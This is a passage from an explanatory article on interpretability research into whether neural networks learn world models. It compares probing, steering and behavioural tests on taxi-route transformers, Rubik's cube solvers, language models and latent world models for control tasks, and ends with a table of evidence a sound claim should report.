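Suppose each column holds only three discs. In position $P$, column 1 contains one disc, and in position $Q$ it contains two. Dropping a disc into column 1 is legal in both, so checking a single move can't reveal whether a model distinguishes them. But dropping two discs into column 1, one after another, is legal only from $P$.

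Let $D$ be the set of sequences that are legal from $P$ but become illegal from $Q$ at the last move. Let $M$ be the set of sequences that the model accepts from $P$ but not from $Q$. The model's recall is

$$\frac{|D \cap M|}{|D|}.$$

The random player accepts every sequence from both positions, so $M$ is empty and its recall is 0. The distinction test combines recall with precision, which measures whether the differences that the model treats as real are real.

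The compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same position and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. A player that picks moves at random passes perfectly because it accepts every continuation, so a high compression score by itself is weak evidence of a world model.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's location. But they did poorly on the tests. A map reconstructed from their routes contained impossible streets, some of which passed over others, and the transformers' navigation broke down when the researchers forced detours.

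The tests need a cutoff, because a neural network gives every sequence at least some probability. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises this dependence on a sensitive cutoff and tests models with adversarial sequences, chosen to make the models fail.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fit a trained model to small artificial datasets consistent with a supposed world model, then study how it extrapolates. If a model trained on planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should extrapolate in a way that fits Newtonian mechanics. The researchers call this method an inductive bias probe, but it doesn't decode anything from the activations.

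### A good map inside a network that gets lost

Bad behaviour doesn't prove that a network lacks a world model either. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of one of the taxi networks, trained on random walks through Manhattan. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

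They then tested whether the network used this record. For a taxi one move from its goal, they subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the network predicted the move that would reach the goal from the new intersection. It never predicted that move without the change, and it did so in only 8% of cases when they added the direction for a random intersection instead.

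Yet this network produced an illegal move on 8.5% of rides in the test behind the strange reconstructed map. Beckmann and colleagues attribute these errors to overlap among the directions that represent thousands of intersections. When the signal for the true location is weak, the signal for another intersection can exceed it, and the network predicts a move that is legal there. More than half of the illegal moves (57%) came when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal. Only 0.1% of positions on rides like those in the training data meet both conditions. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of fully legal rides rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the share of successful detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

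The compression score was also misleading about where the network failed. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, the activations correctly encoded the shared intersection at the end of both routes. The network lost track of its position later, during the long continuations.

This is strong evidence that the network has an internal map, but it only partly rebuts the original criticism. The network still failed many detours after the signal was strengthened. The networks trained on shortest routes, with or without simulated traffic, did much worse. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections could be decoded from them with 90% accuracy, and they completed at most 0.2% of detours, so the verdict of Vafa and colleagues looks right for those networks.

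Even they had learned something about the city, though. Beckmann and colleagues found directions in their activations that encode which way the goal lies, and changing these made the taxi head in a chosen direction, with a typical error of about 25 degrees. A researcher who probed only for intersections would have missed this information.

The network trained on random walks also tends to store intersections with the same legal moves close together. Beckmann and colleagues note that Vafa, Chang and colleagues found a similar grouping in sequence models and viewed it critically. In the taxi network, the grouping coexists with an accurate map. It even makes confusing two intersections less harmful, because a move that is legal at one is usually legal at the other.

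### Reading a state and changing it

The experiments on activations show that decoding a variable and changing the network's behaviour through it are different things. The best direction for one can be a poor choice for the other. Suppose a layer holds

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = b,$$

and the later layers compute $a$ as $h_1 - h_2$ and $b$ as $h_2$. A linear probe for $a$ learns the weights $(1, -1)$. But adding $(1, -1)$ to the activations raises $a$ by 2 and also lowers $b$ by 1. To raise $a$ alone, one has to add $(1, 0)$, which gives a worse readout because $h_1$ also contains $b$.

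Beckmann and colleagues observed this in a network trained on shortest routes. The directions learned by a probe identified the intersection with 92.3% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 53.9% for the directions found by averaging. But using the probe's directions to move the taxi succeeded in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions.

Probing can also become more accurate during training while steering becomes less reliable. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on random walks and tested in two ways whether it encoded the streets between intersections. In the first test, a linear probe predicted which intersection a given move would lead to. Its accuracy rose from 72.4% at training step 30,000 to 82.6% at step 300,000. In the steering test, they added the direction for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked whether the signal for the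 correct next intersection was among the five that grew most. The success rate fell from 59.3% to 32.2% over the same period.

A failed intervention can be as hard to interpret as a failed probe. The researchers attribute the decline in steering to the test itself, rather than to the network using the streets less as it encoded them better. The test replaces most of the route with average activations and supplies only one earlier position, whereas the trained network normally uses several. Over the same steps, the share of intersections to which they could move the taxi in more than half of their attempts rose from 66.7% to 88.1%, so the network had not stopped using the taxi's location in general.

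#### Steering without a readable answer

A function vector is a direction that makes a language model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. *Steerable but Not Decodable* computed these vectors by subtracting a model's average activations on plain prompts from its average activations on prompts with 15 worked examples. Adding the vector to the activations for a new plain prompt often produced the right answer.

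The study compared steering with how well the answer could be read from the activations without the vector. It tested the latter by applying the model's output layer to each hidden layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked in more than 10% of cases, but the right answer was among the output layer's ten highest-ranked words in fewer than 10% of cases at every hidden layer. For capitals in one version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, but the output layer ranked the answer in the top ten in 5.6% of cases. A non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations.

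This result shows that steering can succeed without a readable answer beforehand. It doesn't show that the model used an answer that was present but unreadable, because the activations came from prompts without the vector, and the answer may not have been there yet. The vector probably acts more like an instruction that makes later layers look up the capital. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a network can use a world model that probes can't read.

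#### Reading the right answer when the output is wrong

Conversely, a model can give a wrong answer even when a probe can read the correct state from its activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested six language models on tracking a variable's value through a Python program. On trials where a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values present would.

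The probe never did better than the models' own output scores, so its results don't show that the models had the right value and lost it before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example of how a network can answer wrongly even though its output scores contain the right value. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the last hidden layer hold $Z$ exactly. The network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z - 2$. The score for answer 1 is always negative, so the network always answers 0. A probe on the hidden layer is right on every error. But only the network's final choice is wrong, because the output scores also determine $Z$: the score for answer 1 is $-2$ when $Z = 0$ and $-1$ when $Z = 1$.

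The result for programs also had limits. On real code that the researchers had run, the probe was not clearly better than guessing among the values present. They acknowledge that some of their data and code are missing from the public release, so others can't yet check everything.

In a simpler task, the prompt listed several pairs and then asked for one item's partner. At an early checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, pushing the activations towards the correct answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, but pushing them towards the answer that the probe decoded repaired only 56. The two methods are identical when the probe is right, so the whole difference comes from cases where it was wrong. The model already responded to pushes towards the correct answer before the probe could reliably decode that answer.

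### Does a more readable state make a better model?

If readable state variables help a network, training it to make them readable should improve its performance. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, using transformers that solve Rubik's cubes. Each network received a scrambled cube and learned to predict the shortest sequence of moves that solves it. It was never given the cube's state after each move, so it had to work that out.

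Some networks also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either in an earlier stage of training or while learning the moves. Linear probes decoded the cube's state better from these networks, and replacing the encoded state with a different one changed their moves more reliably. Reinforcement learning then rewarded all the networks for solving cubes, and those trained to predict the cube's state solved more cubes afterwards.

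Gupta and colleagues varied only the amount of state prediction across 41 networks for each size of cube. The correlation between probe accuracy and the improvement from reinforcement learning was 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the 3×3×3 cube. After they removed the networks with the lowest probe accuracy, leaving 34, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84. They did this because networks that had barely trained on state prediction behaved unusually, but removing them makes the higher correlations less convincing.

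More state prediction also gives the model more training on how cubes work, which could improve both the probe scores and the solutions. The experiment shows that learning to predict the state helped, but not that making the state more readable caused the improvement. When state prediction and move prediction shared a fixed amount of data, long training runs worked best when only about an eighth of the data went to state prediction.

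The extra probe term in Flappy Bird also improved predictions, but a readable state doesn't always help. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three systems that control simple physical devices, such as a cart balancing a pole. Each system encodes its observations as a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that state will change after an action.

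Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call such a system faithful if no two real states share a latent state and if

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$. Here $f$ gives the true next state, $r$ encodes a state, and $\hat f$ is the learned prediction. In other words, encoding the current state and predicting the next one should give the same result as letting the real device move and then encoding where it ended up.

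A probe on the encoded state tests only what the encoder $r$ preserves, not whether the learned dynamics $\hat f$ are right. In one simulation, a planner had perfect access to the state but made noisy predictions about the future. As the noise increased, the planner's performance fell, but probes still recovered the state with an $R^2$ of 1.

The researchers also gave the systems the true velocities, which are hard to infer from images. In one system, LeWM, this cut the error in decoding velocity from 10.2% to 1.3% of the error with shuffled labels. But LeWM's reward on the cart task rose only from 151 to 178, compared with 757 for a version that received the full physical state. Another system, DreamerV3, performed worse with the velocities than without them.

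Good performance apparently didn't require accurate long-range predictions either. When a third system, TD-MPC2, received one image at a time plus the velocities, its predictions of the latent state had an $R^2$ of 0.795 after 10 steps but only 0.05 after 30. It still earned a reward of 865, compared with 878 when it received the full physical state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples from simple tasks, not as a claim about all world models.

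One experiment suggests that networks, not only probes, benefit from having information in a readable form. LeWM received the full physical state scrambled by a reversible function, so no information was lost. It still solved the cart task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two or three. A readable state seems to help when a network would otherwise struggle to find the state, provided that the network can also predict from it and act on it.

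### What a sound claim should report

"The network has a world model" can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| The state is decodable | The variables, kind of probe, layer and position, with scores on held-out data |
| Training made it decodable | The same scores for several untrained networks and for the raw input |
| The network uses it | The effect of changing it, compared with equally large changes in random directions |
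| The network predicts how it changes | The accuracy of predictions many steps ahead |
| The behaviour follows the true rules | Tests on sequences that differ from the training data |

Saying that the taxi network "has learned and uses a map of Manhattan" conflates evidence that coordinates can be decoded from the network with evidence that it uses its record of which intersection it is at. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a linear readout that predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.988, compared with 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude on a network with random weights. Training therefore seems to have made the coordinates much easier to decode, although the readout had a fixed penalty on large weights, which could have lowered the untrained scores. They also showed that the network uses its record of the current intersection, but they did not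 test whether it uses the coordinates.

Researchers who claim that a model has not learned a world model should likewise report which variables, probes and positions they tried, and whether the untrained baseline left room for improvement. For Flappy Bird, the evidence supports the claim that ordinary training did not make the remaining variables easier for a linear probe to decode from the LSTM's hidden state, but not the claim that the LSTM had no model of the game.
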